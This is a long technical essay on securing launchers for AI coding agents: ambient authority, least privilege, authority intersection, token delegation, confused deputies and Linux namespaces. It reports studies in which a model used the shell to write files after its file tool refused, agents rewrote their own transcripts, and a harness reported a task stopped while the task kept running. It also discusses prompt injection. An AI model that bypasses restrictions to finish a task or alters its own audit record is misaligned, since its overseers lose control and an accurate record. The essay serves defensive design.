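# The Trusted Computing Base of an AI Agent Launch: Construction, Privilege Disposal, Revocation and Audit

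## Starting an AI agent and the code that must be trusted

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands and calling services over a network. The model produces only text. A program called the harness finds the tool calls in that text, carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are coding agents that work this way. Developers commonly run them on their own machines to work on their own files.

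Whatever starts an AI agent determines how much the agent can do. A launcher is a program built for this job. It checks who is asking for an agent, works out what the agent may do, builds a restricted environment with matching credentials, gives up its own special privileges and then starts the agent. A launcher's main appeal is that it can be short, perhaps short enough for one person to read in an afternoon. If a session's safety depends on a small piece of code, people can check that code. That condition is doubtful, because a short launcher can depend on a very large trusted computing base (TCB), the term security engineers use for all the components whose failure could break a stated security property.

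### Whose authority the agent runs with

Suppose Ana, a developer, has read, write and admin rights on 40 repositories (a repository is a project's files and their history). A test is failing in one of them, "billing", and she wants an agent to fix it within 30 minutes.

Suppose she just types the agent's name into a terminal. The operating system creates a process, a running program with its own private memory, and the harness runs in it. Between that process and the rest of the machine stands the kernel, the core of the operating system. A process can compute what it likes in its own memory, but to open a file or send something over the network it has to ask the kernel. For files, the kernel decides largely by user ID, a number that each process carries and that records whose process it is. A new process normally inherits the ID of its parent. So the harness gets Ana's ID, and so does every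 command that the harness runs. (One ID is special: for user 0, or root, the kernel waives nearly all of these checks.)

Ana's ID gives her agent access to much that is unrelated to a failing test. Her home directory holds credentials, which are data that prove to a service that their holder may do something. One of them is the token that the code-hosting service accepts in place of her password. The service has no way to distinguish Ana's use of the token from her agent's. If the token carries all her rights, the agent can rewrite any of the 40 repositories, and with the admin rights it can probably delete one or change who else has access. The agent would then hold 120 rights, three on each repository. The task needs only read and write on billing, and nobody decided to give the agent the other 118.

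This surplus is called ambient authority. A program's authority is the set of effects it can have, directly or through requests to others. Authority is ambient when the program has it because of who runs it, rather than because someone granted it for the task. The documentation of *ambient-authority*, a small library for the Rust programming language, gives a working test that counts as ambient anything a program can do to the outside world without a handle for it. A handle is a reference the program holds to one particular thing, such as an open file.

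Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain how ordinary systems came to work this way. Each resource has an access control list that names who may use it, and somebody has to keep the names current. That is easy when the names belong to people but hard when they belong to processes, which come and go all the time. So designers gave rights to user accounts, and every process under an account shares them. An administrator can create an account for one program, but two running copies of that program still share it. Miller and colleagues knew of no list-based system that gave each process its own rights.

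This coarseness, they argue, makes it hard to start a new process with only the rights it needs. They trace a different failure, the confused deputy, to ambient authority. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves. In a list-based system, naming a resource is separate from having the right to use it, so a program that takes a file name from a stranger opens the file with its own rights. An agent that has 118 rights it doesn't need and reads text from strangers is highly exposed to this failure.

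### Trusted for what?

The usual definition of the TCB depends on a stated property, which people tend to leave out. Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, calls a component trusted if it has to work for the system to meet its specification, and adds that a trusted system must be trusted *for something*. "The TCB of Ana's session" is therefore undefined until somebody states the property that the session must satisfy.

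If the property is that the agent changes no repository other than billing, the base includes the hosting service that checks the token, the program that issued the token, the launcher, and the kernel that keeps the agent away from Ana's other tokens. If the property is that the agent can do nothing after 30 minutes, the base also includes a clock and the code that acts when the time is up. If the property is that the fix is correct, the model itself has to work, which no launcher can ensure. The first two properties should hold however the model and the harness misbehave, so both stay outside the base for those properties.

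Lampson illustrates a small TCB with an elevator. The control system may be very complicated, but a simple brake stops the car if it moves too fast. The brake depends on nothing else, so it is the only part that has to work to keep passengers safe from a fall. A launcher is meant to serve the same purpose, but it depends on other components, and Lampson's other rule is that anything a TCB component depends on is also in the TCB. That includes the kernel, the service that confirms Ana's identity, the files that list her rights, and the people who set those rights. A claim that the base is small therefore needs an inventory of all of these as well as a line count for the launcher.

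Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* uses a definition from the US National Security Agency (NSA): a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee seen selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. A component becomes trusted as soon as a design relies on it, with no extra work, but making it trustworthy takes review, testing and sometimes proof, and larger components need more of that work.

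### Checks that hold

What would a trustworthy check on an agent look like? A US Air Force study answered the general version in 1972 with the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access by a program to a resource against a record of what the program may do. It has to meet three criteria:

- Programs cannot get at the resource without invoking it.
- The programs it governs cannot tamper with it.
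- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security machinery, so it must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

The kernel's file check does well on the first two counts. Ana's harness has no ordinary route to the disk except through the kernel, and it cannot write to the kernel's memory. On the third count a mainstream kernel, at tens of millions of lines, does badly. (The bar is reachable: seL4, a very small kernel, has a mathematical proof of correctness.)

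By contrast, a rule in the agent's instructions, such as "work only in the billing directory", can help the agent do good work but enforces nothing. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) find in *Ring-0 by Default* that rules of this kind fail all three criteria. The model may not follow the rule. The untrusted material that the rule should control can override it, because both reach the model in the same stream of text. Nobody can verify the rule either, since its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour people cannot inspect.

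*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists principles that designers of such checks still rely on. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. For Ana's agent, that means read and write access to billing for half an hour.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommend economy of mechanism, or keeping the design small and simple, because an error that grants too much access does not show up in normal use. Ana's agent fixes the test equally well with two rights or with 120, so successful sessions will not reveal that a launcher grants too many. Somebody has to find the error by reading the code, which is only possible if the code is small.

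Under fail-safe defaults, the mechanism denies all access except what it lists as permitted. The reason is again that people notice the resulting mistakes. If someone leaves billing off the list of permitted repositories, the agent stops working and Ana complains within minutes. If the mechanism listed forbidden repositories instead, the agent could reach any repository left off by mistake, and nobody would complain.

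### Three ways for the agent to go wrong

The agent may be acting on bad information. A file in billing, a web page or the output of a tool can contain text that works as an instruction, because the model receives instructions and data through one channel. This attack is called prompt injection, and Li and colleagues identify it with the confused deputy in the original sense.

The agent may also make mistakes without an attacker being involved. Or it may pursue a goal that it acquired by accident in training, and it may hide this. An agent that makes mistakes will hit a gap in its restrictions by chance, while an agent with its own goal may search for one.

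A launcher cannot detect from outside which case applies, and a sound design does not depend on the answer. The designer assumes that the agent will attempt anything its authority allows, and checks whether the stated property still holds. People have treated their own software differently. In many systems, as Lampson observed, any program that a user runs can reach everything the user can. People accepted this because they assumed that a program, even an unreliable one, was unlikely to do intolerable damage.

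*Ring-0 by Default* gives mixed evidence on whether current models misbehave often enough to justify these measures. In 99 of 99 valid runs with a real model, the agent preserved another program's simultaneous edit to a file, mostly without any check that would have forced it to. But when Gemini CLI's model had a task that involved writing a file outside its permitted directory, it used the shell to write the file in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. No attacker was involved, and the model bypassed the restriction to complete its task.

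The assumption depends on the kernel, the hardware and the administrators being sound, which is what it means for them to be in the TCB. It also doesn't cover harm *within* the agent's authority. An agent with write access to billing can put bad code there, however good the launcher is.

### How present coding agents compare with an operating system

Li and colleagues published *Ring-0 by Default* in October 2026. The title refers to processor privilege levels. The kernel runs in ring 0, where it can do anything, and ordinary programs run in ring 3. The title is a metaphor for the inside of the agent, where there is only one privilege level. Ana's request, a stranger's web page and a tool's output all reach the same model, and by default whatever the model outputs runs with Ana's full authority. The agent itself still runs in ring 3 as an ordinary program, and the kernel refuses it whatever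 it would refuse Ana.

They started from 116 mechanisms in operating-system textbooks, rather than from known attacks, and looked for the counterpart of each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature. Eleven had an equivalent. Sixty-five had none, and most of those were protections, such as limits on resource use and audit records that the audited program cannot alter. In 26 cases the function existed, but its protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that another path bypasses. They rate this group as the most dangerous because the system looks protected. The remaining 14 exist in agents but behave so differently that the old reasoning about them no longer applies.

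Of the 116 verdicts behind those counts, 84 come from analysis of documents and design, and "missing" means that Li and colleagues found no counterpart. To test the approach, they ran thirteen experiments covering 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, each in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In some runs, a fixed script issued the tool calls instead of the model, which shows what the harness blocks regardless of the model. In others, a real model chose the calls. Sixteen mechanisms behaved as the analysis had predicted, seven needed a more precise description, and two moved from "missing" to "present but weakly protected".

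The results that matter most for starting and stopping an agent are these ("bypass" is the mode in which the product does not stop to ask for approval):

| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool writes outside the workspace, bypass mode | Allows it | Allows it | Refuses |
| Shell makes the same write, bypass mode | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Agent rewrites its own transcript, bypass mode | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails, because of an unrelated filter |
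| Resumed session loads a forged record as a message from the user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harness stops a background task | Reports success, but the process keeps running | Stops it | Has no tool for this |

Gemini CLI's file tool has a sound check, but it doesn't contain the agent because it covers only that tool and the agent has others. Codex CLI does better outside bypass mode because the kernel enforces its sandbox on the whole process, whichever tool the agent uses. The transcript results mean that an agent can often edit the record of its own actions, and that a later session will treat that record as accurate. When a developer tells Claude Code to stop a task, it can report success while the task keeps running.

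Sub-agents, the helper agents that an agent starts for part of a job, could write outside the workspace exactly when their parent could in all 45 runs, so delegation did not narrow authority. Under all three products, one process could also read secrets such as API keys from the environment of another process with the same user ID. This follows from how the kernel assigns rights, and it is a strong reason not to run an agent under Ana's ID.

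The experiments cover particular versions of three products with a single model. Five successes in five runs are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The experiments show whether a boundary exists but do not measure how often attacks succeed.

Li and colleagues conclude that the missing protections have to go inside the agent, in the harness, and that a sandbox around the whole agent doesn't close those gaps. They are right about the gaps, and a launcher doesn't close any of the 65 either. It treats everything inside the agent as untrusted and limits the damage a failure there can do, which for Ana means damage to one repository instead of 40.

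### Ana's session, step by step

With a launcher in place, Ana's request goes through six steps before any model output has an effect.

1. *Authenticate.* The launcher establishes that the request really comes from Ana.
2. *Derive.* It works out the agent's authority from her rights and the task: read and write on billing, nothing on the other 39 repositories, no admin rights, and an end after 30 minutes. Passing on authority that is no wider than one's own, and usually narrower, is attenuation.
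3. *Build.* It creates the agent's surroundings. These include namespaces, which determine what files, processes and network interfaces the agent can so much as name, and credentials that carry only the derived authority.
4. *Verify.* It compares what it has built with what it derived, and goes no further if they differ or if it cannot tell.
5. *Drop.* It gives up its privilege in such a way that it cannot get it back.
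6. *Start.* It runs the harness.

The launcher needs privilege for the middle of this list because an ordinary process, unlike a root process, cannot simply take on another user's ID. If the launcher dropped its privilege too early, it could not finish building. If it started the harness before dropping its privilege, it would give the agent root, which is far worse than giving it Ana's account.

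The launch has now created a session, which is one run of the agent with its processes, namespaces, credentials and any work it delegates. Step 5 deliberately removed the launcher's power over the session, but some of what Ana wants still requires privilege. Termination stops the session's processes and the work they started. Revocation makes its credentials unusable before they would have expired. Audit records what the agent does in a place where the agent cannot change the record. Separate trusted services must do these things, running alongside the agent and keeping their privilege for the full 30 minutes. If Ana changes her mind in minute 12, she needs the termination service to work, and if the agent has already copied its token to another machine, she needs the revocation service too.

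## Authenticating the request and deriving the agent's authority

Ana's launcher must identify who is making the request and what it is about to start before it can set the agent's permissions. Authentication means checking a claimed identity, which can be that of the person who made the request, the machine and process that sent it, or the agent's code and configuration. Checking one of these gives no information about the others.

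If Ana works on the same machine as the launcher, the launcher gets the sender's user ID from the kernel. If she works remotely, she logs in. Either way, the check shows that the request came from Ana's account but not that she typed it, because every program running under her ID passes the same check, including any agent she started without a launcher.

The services the launcher depends on need the check on the machine and process. For example, before a token service issues a credential for Ana's session, it must confirm that the caller is the company's launcher on a company machine, not a program Ana downloaded.

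To authenticate the agent, the launcher can compute a hash of the harness, its standing instructions and its list of tools. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes, so if it matches the hash of the approved version, nothing has been altered. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's identity cover who built it, what code it runs and who authorised its deployment. The launcher often cannot hash the model, because it runs on the developer's servers. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model and its training, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

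An agent can pass all three checks and still do harm or fail to do what Ana intends. As Otsuka and colleagues note, the same model can respond differently to the same input, and injected text can redirect an agent without changing the model. Authentication identifies who and what is involved, so the limits on the agent must come from elsewhere.

### Giving a process an identity

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is an open standard for proving what a process is when it doesn't already hold a secret, and SPIRE is software that implements it. They identify workloads, which are pieces of software deployed for a single purpose. Each workload gets a name and a signed, short-lived document that proves the name to other services.

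SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the procedure. A SPIRE process on each machine first proves to a central server which machine it is on. It might present an identity document from the cloud provider, which the server checks with the provider. The server then sends it the entries for that machine. Each entry pairs a name with the properties a process must have to receive it, such as a user ID or the location of its program file. When the launcher requests its identity over a local connection, the SPIRE process gets the caller's process ID from the kernel, looks up the caller's properties and compares them with the entries. If they match, it gives the launcher its own identity document.

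The result is reliable only if the kernel's information and the administrators' entries are correct, so both belong in the TCB. SPIFFE also assumes that a malicious workload cannot steal another workload's credentials, but leaves others to ensure this. Li and colleagues found that this assumption fails between processes with the same user ID, so two sessions that share an ID could take each other's identities even if SPIRE issued them correctly.

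### Authority as an intersection

With the identities settled, the launcher can derive the session's authority. A sound rule keeps only the rights that appear in all of four sets:

session authority = user's rights ∩ agent profile ∩ task grant ∩ organisation policy

The user's rights are what Ana may do at the moment of launch. The agent profile is what this kind of agent may do, whoever starts it. The task grant is what this job calls for, and the organisation policy is what the company lets any agent do.

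Suppose Ana's company has 200 repositories, with read, write and admin rights on each, for a total of 600 rights. Ana holds all three rights on 40 repositories, or 120 rights. The profile for coding agents allows read and write on any repository but no admin, which is 400 rights. Company policy bars agents from writing to five repositories that hold deployment keys, all of them among Ana's 40. The task grant is read and write on the billing repository.

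| Set applied | Rights left |
|---|---|
| Ana's rights | 120 |
| and the agent profile (no admin) | 80 |
| and organisation policy (no writing to five repositories) | 75 |
| and the task grant (read and write on billing) | 2 |

The task grant alone would also have given the agent 2 rights, but the other sets matter when the grant is wrong. If somebody sets it to "everything" by mistake, the agent gets 75 rights and still can't delete a repository. If Ana lost her write access to billing this morning, the agent gets 1 right and can read the code but not change it. Time limits work the same way, and the earliest expiry applies.

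An intersection contains only what all its sets share, so the agent cannot have a right that Ana lacks. The order of the sets doesn't matter, and adding another set never enlarges the result.

A union, by contrast, gives the agent rights that Ana lacks. Combining her 120 rights with the profile's 400 gives the agent 440, of which 320 are on repositories she can't open. Any employee could then read the whole company's code by starting an agent. This happens, usually by accident, if the launcher gives the agent both a shared service account and Ana's token.

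The "same as the user" default leaves the agent with the 118 surplus rights, and whenever Ana gains a right, her agents gain it too. This default is more tempting because an agent with all of Ana's rights never fails for lack of one. A launcher must treat a missing task grant as an empty set of rights, because treating it as "no restriction" would apply the same default by accident.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) expresses a two-set version of the rule in a formal authorisation language: an agent may view a resource only if its session is in the right scope and a user with access has delegated to the agent. GitHub applies a similar rule to apps that act for a user. According to GitHub, the app's token carries only the permissions that both the user and the app have. If the app can reach repositories A and B, and the user can reach B and C, the token reaches only B. The launcher can also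 restrict the token to one repository by giving its ID. But GitHub ignores that restriction if the app or the user has no access to that repository, so a wrong ID could presumably produce a token for every repository that both can reach. The launcher should therefore use GitHub's interface to list what the token reaches before anyone uses it.

On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, one of the sets can easily be left out. A program there can take on a role, which is a named bundle of permissions, and supply a session policy to narrow it. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the session gets the intersection of the two, but AWS doesn't evaluate the caller's own permissions. If the role can delete files that Ana can't, her agent can delete them too, unless the launcher writes her limits into the session policy. AWS also combines some permissions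 by union. According to its *Policy evaluation logic*, it takes the union of the permissions attached to a user and those attached to a resource in the same account, while company-wide policies narrow the result by intersection. An explicit deny overrides any permission.

### Where the task grant comes from

Ana's rights and the company's policy are already on file, but the task grant is new for every session, and Ana has only asked for a fix to a failing test. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) classifies existing systems partly by how they turn the user's input into a policy. In some, fixed code translates what the user specified. In others, an AI model translates it, or predicts the policy from the request.

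The permissions a task needs can be predicted fairly well from its description. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, built a system that grants a permission only if the department's ceiling, a classifier that reads the task description, and the company's prohibitions all allow it. The evaluation used 600 task descriptions for an invented company and 15 possible permissions weighted by risk. The ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure of an agent that holds all 15 permissions. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%, so most of the reduction came from reading the task description.

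That percentage also counts permissions that the classifier wrongly removed. Of 100 test tasks, 21 lacked at least one permission they needed, which is above the 10% limit Noyan had set beforehand for deployment. The classifier will also grant too much if an attacker has influenced the task description.

A classifier that sets the task grant is part of the TCB for the property that the agent changes only billing. Noyan's classifier has 355 million parameters, too many to review by hand. Ana's launcher can avoid using a classifier by having her pick the repository from a list, so that ordinary code produces the grant. This is slightly less convenient for her, and tasks that don't fit the list need another route.

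### Acting for Ana or as Ana

The code-hosting service must also identify who is making a request. Under impersonation, the agent appears as Ana, so the service can't distinguish the two. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity, and its requests show that it is acting for Ana. Either can give the agent the same two rights, but delegation lets somebody find out later whether Ana or her agent deleted a file, or block the agent without blocking Ana.

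Many organisations don't make the distinction. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and the rest use shared keys or credentials inherited from people.

OAuth, the usual framework for giving an application limited access to someone's account, has a standard way to express delegation. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), define a request that trades existing tokens for a new one. For Ana's session it would go as follows:

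1. The launcher sends the authorisation server a *subject token*, which represents Ana, and an *actor token*, which represents the agent. It names the service where it wants to use the new token and the scope it wants, here read and write on billing.
2. The server validates both tokens. Ana's token may contain a "may act" claim that names who is allowed to act for her, and the server can check the agent against it.
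3. The server applies its own policy and issues a new token. The token's subject is Ana, its "act" (actor) claim names the agent, and its lifetime is 1,800 seconds, or 30 minutes.

If the launcher sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation, since the server has no actor to record.

The actor claim records who is acting but doesn't narrow the agent's authority. Jones and colleagues recommend limiting scope and lifetime, but they leave the policy to whoever runs the server, so the intersection happens only if someone has configured it on the server or in the launcher. If the agent delegates to a sub-agent, the new token can nest the earlier actor claim inside the current one to record the history of delegation. Services must ignore the earlier actors when they decide on access, so any narrowing has to happen when the server issues the token.

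Deployed systems fall somewhere in between. When an app acts for a user, GitHub's logs list the user as the actor but mark the access as made through an app's token. In the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that current specifications give no consistent way to represent a delegated actor such as an agent. Under the draft, a token would separately name the registered application, the person whose authority the token carries and the actor using that authority.

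### The confused deputy

An agent can use its authority for the wrong person even when all identities and the record of delegation are correct. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident that gave this failure its name. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, a compiler in the directory SYSX kept usage statistics there, so administrators gave it a licence to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing data was lost.

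Better authentication would not have helped, because the user was a real customer, the compiler was genuine, and its licence was valid. In Hardy's account, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which to use for a given file. In effect, it ran with the combined authority of both.

Checking the file name doesn't work well either. The compiler's developers couldn't have checked for "SYSX", because that name didn't exist when they wrote the code, and some users were entitled to send output there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's answer was the capability, a handle that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user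 with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

The intersection leaves a stranger 2 rights to misuse instead of 120, though the stranger's text can still make Ana's agent a confused deputy. The launcher can become one too, because it runs as root and takes names from Ana, such as the directory to work in. If it opens that directory with root's authority, Ana can start an agent on files she isn't allowed to read. So the launcher should use Ana's rights to open whatever she names, and pass the open handle on.

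### Hard cases

Suppose a project instructions file in billing has a line saying that agents also need write access to a second repository, "shared-lib". *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes information that may influence a decision from a source that may grant authority. The project file is only the former, because otherwise anyone who can edit billing could set rights on shared-lib. The launcher can show the line to Ana, who may add shared-lib to the task grant if she agrees. The launcher can, however, let the file *remove* rights. This adds a fifth set to the intersection, and an attacker could use it at most to stop the agent from working, which Ana will notice.

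A sub-agent that Ana's agent starts should get only the part of the agent's authority that the sub-task needs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) requires a delegating agent to pass on only the resources that the sub-task needs. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026) treats an agent's permissions as a lease that denies by default, expires, and passes to another agent only through an operation that narrows it. But the parent agent is untrusted, so nobody can rely on it to narrow the sub-agent's permissions. The launcher can guarantee only that a sub-agent inside the session gets at most the session's 2 rights. Enforcing a tighter limit requires a trusted service that is still running after launch.

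During a scheduled run, such as a nightly job that repairs failing tests, Ana is not there to supply the first set. The company could store a long-lived credential of hers, such as the refresh token that OAuth provides for this purpose. GitHub's lasts six months. The job would then run in her name long after she had forgotten about it. Alternatively, the job can have its own identity and a recorded grant from the company. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a company that sells such a system, takes this second approach. It holds that a scheduled workflow acts for an identified organisation and that an agent never has authority of its own to contribute. Under either arrangement, the launcher should recompute the intersection every night, because the rights may have changed since somebody set up the schedule. A request for more rights has to fail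 or wait until morning, because nobody is there to approve it.

### Fixing authority at launch or letting it grow

The remaining hard case is a task that turns out to need more authority than the agent was given. Twelve minutes in, Ana's agent finds that the fault is in shared-lib. This will happen often because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, an agent's plan is usually incomplete when somebody delegates authority to it, and the agent may discover what it needs only by looking.

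If authority is fixed at launch, the agent reports the problem and stops, and Ana starts a new session with a wider grant. The main argument for this, from Noyan, is that the decision rests on the task description, which an agent compromised later cannot influence. Also, no component has to keep running with the power to grant rights, which keeps the TCB smaller. And the wider grant goes to a fresh agent rather than one that has been reading strangers' text for twelve minutes. The drawback is interrupted work, and Noyan's figure of 21 tasks in 100 suggests there would be a lot of it.

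*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) argues for letting an agent's authority grow, because interruptions wear people down and users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. The agent starts with a small baseline of rights and can lease more within an envelope that its owner has set. Each lease draws on a budget, and uses more of it the more powerful the right is and the more often the agent has asked. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of rights regardless of the budget, such as reading strangers' text and private data in a session that can also publish. Sub-agents share their parent's budget.

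Parkinson and colleagues give a worked example that resembles Ana's task. An agent that may access 50 repositories has to fix a failing build. It leases read access first, asks for write access six minutes later, and gives up both six minutes after that. With a fixed grant for the whole job, it would have held write access for longer. In the same simulation, an agent receives an injected instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The ceiling blocks publication, but the agent holds access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget runs out. If its authority had been fixed to the original task of summarising public issues, it would have had access to none of them. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the design, and they leave open whether a real agent would respond to the prices.

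The two positions are similar in that somebody sets an outer limit in advance. A security property has to rest on that limit, since an untrusted agent may ask for everything inside it. Letting the grant grow on request is worthwhile when the envelope is narrow, say billing and shared-lib, and leases then shorten the time that the agent holds each right. With an envelope of 50 repositories, safety depends on the ceiling, the budget and the service that enforces them, all of which join the TCB. For a 30-minute job like Ana's, a fixed grant and an occasional restart seem better.

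### Configured and actual authority

The intersection lists only permissions, which can understate the agent's authority. If the company's build system automatically deploys every change to billing, an agent with permission to write there can also change the live service. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. Permissions that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination, and an agent that cannot access some data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it.

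Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured the gap in three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. They drew up 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a file of credentials. For each outcome they worked out the smallest groups of participants that could bring it about, where a participant is the user, the main agent (the "assistant"), a sub-agent or an AI reviewer. They derived three measures from these groups:

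- *System Authority* is the share of the 599 outcomes that some group can bring about.
- *Authority Separation* is the number of participants needed for an outcome, averaged over the reachable outcomes.
- *Principal Authority* belongs to one participant. It scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other, 1/3 if it needs two others, and 0 if it plays no necessary part. The measure is the average over all 599.

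In Codex's Ask mode, for example, the assistant can bring about 318 outcomes on its own and another 279 with the user's approval. Its Principal Authority is (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764.

Chen and colleagues examined 13 configurations, and these are the most telling:

| Configuration | Reachable outcomes (of 599) | Authority Separation | Assistant's Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
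| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |

A mode's name is a poor guide to how many outcomes it can reach. Codex's Full Access adds only two outcomes to those reachable in Ask and Auto, but it removes the second participant, who is the user in Ask and an AI reviewer in Auto. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the ordinary file-editing tool but reaches the same 537 outcomes as Build, because the shell remains available. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and its reachable outcomes fall from 552 to 76.

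Sub-agents mostly received the full authority of the agent that started them instead of a part of it. Codex's sub-agents had the same score as the assistant that started them. In OpenCode, even the sub-agent for exploring code had the main agent's score of 0.896. Gemini CLI's investigator was an exception, scoring 0.115 because it could only read.

The measures count every outcome equally, whether trivial or disastrous, and describe what is possible in particular versions, not what is likely. They also count a reviewer as a full participant however carelessly it approves, so the separation in Codex's Ask mode may be worth little if users accept nearly every prompt. Any route that Chen and colleagues missed would make the real reach larger than they report.

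Most of these settings change who has to approve an action without changing which outcomes are reachable. Ana's launcher has to change which outcomes are reachable. Her agent and its sub-agents, alone or together, should not be able to alter the other 39 repositories, and a list of disabled tools cannot establish that they are unable to.

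## Building the agent's namespaces and credentials

The launcher now has a short list of rights for Ana's agent: read and write on billing, for 30 minutes. It must build an environment that gives the agent those rights and no others. On Ana's own machine it does this mostly with namespaces, because the kernel lets a process name only what its namespaces contain. But the hosted copy of billing is on another company's machine, where Ana's kernel can't enforce anything, so the agent's access there depends on the credential it presents.

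### Namespaces in Plan 9 and Linux

Traditional Unix has one tree of file names for the whole machine. Plan 9, an operating system from Bell Labs, lets each group of processes have its own. Pike, Presotto and colleagues, in *The Use of Name Spaces in Plan 9*, describe the two system calls that assemble a tree:

- *mount* takes an open connection to a service and attaches the service's files at a chosen directory.
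- *bind* takes a file or directory that the process can already see and makes it visible at a second place.

Either call can replace the chosen directory's contents or add to them. A new process can share its parent's tree, so that a change by either affects both, or get a copy to change independently. It can also start with an empty tree, according to capOS's *Research*, a set of design notes for a newer operating system.

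Plan 9 presents nearly everything as files. Network connections appear under /net and running processes under /proc, so a parent that leaves /net out of a child's file tree cuts off the child's network access. But names that begin with # refer to kernel devices directly, whatever the tree contains, so the parent has to block those separately. Pike and colleagues put the kernel that enforces all this at 25,000 lines for a multiprocessor machine, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream kernel today.

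Linux took up the idea in pieces, with a separate kind of namespace for each kind of resource. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight kinds, and four of them do most of the work in Ana's session:

- A mount namespace has its own tree of files.
- A PID (process ID) namespace has its own list of processes.
- A network namespace has its own network interfaces and ports.
- A user namespace has its own user IDs, so a process can be root inside it and an ordinary user outside.

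Creating most kinds of namespace requires part of root's privilege. Linux calls such parts capabilities, but they differ from Hardy's capabilities, which are handles to particular objects. The exception is the user namespace, which an ordinary process can create. According to Linux man-pages' *user namespaces*, that process then has every privilege inside the new namespace and none in the one it came from. It can use those privileges to create the other kinds of namespace. It still cannot perform some operations that no namespace governs, and Ubuntu's *user_namespaces* gives loading a kernel module and setting the system clock as examples.

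Ana could build a session without a privileged launcher, but outside the namespace the agent would have her user ID. Giving the agent a separate ID requires a privileged launcher. With a separate ID, an agent that escapes its namespaces has an account that owns nothing, and the kernel's ordinary permission checks still apply to Ana's files.

### Building Ana's session from nothing

A new process on Linux shares all its parent's namespaces unless the programmer asks for something else, and a new mount namespace begins as a copy of the old tree, so it is easy to share too much by accident. Ericson (2026), in *Null Namespaces*, a proposal to the kernel's developers, objects that the shortest program gives a new process the most privileges when it should give the fewest.

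A launcher traditionally replaces the copied tree by building a new tree in one corner of it, switching to the new tree and detaching the old one. If it skips the last step, the process it starts can still reach everything on the machine. The change *vfs nullfs* (2026) gave Linux 7.0 a permanently empty file system. Brauner (2026), in a reply to Ericson, describes a newer option that starts a process with this empty file system as its whole tree. A launcher that uses this option has nothing to remove, although it can still add too much.

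For Ana's session, the launcher could proceed as follows:

1. *Start empty.* It creates a process in new namespaces of every kind. The file tree contains nothing, the process list contains only the new process, and the network leads nowhere.
2. *Add system files, read-only.* It lays a small in-memory file system over the empty root, makes some directories there, and binds the compiler, the libraries and the harness into them. The agent can run the compiler but can't replace it.
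3. *Add one writable repository.* It binds a copy of billing at /work and adds scratch space at /tmp, which disappears with the session.
4. *Mount a new process list.* Linux also shows processes as files under /proc. The launcher mounts a fresh /proc from inside the new PID namespace, because the machine's own /proc would show the agent all of Ana's other processes.
5. *Add one network route.* It passes in a socket (an endpoint for communication between programs) that leads to a proxy outside the session. The proxy forwards requests to the model's provider, the code-hosting service and the package registry, and refuses all others.

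NanoClaw's *security model* describes a similar agent runner. The agent sees exactly the directories on its mount table, which include neither the user's home directory nor .ssh, where people keep their login keys.

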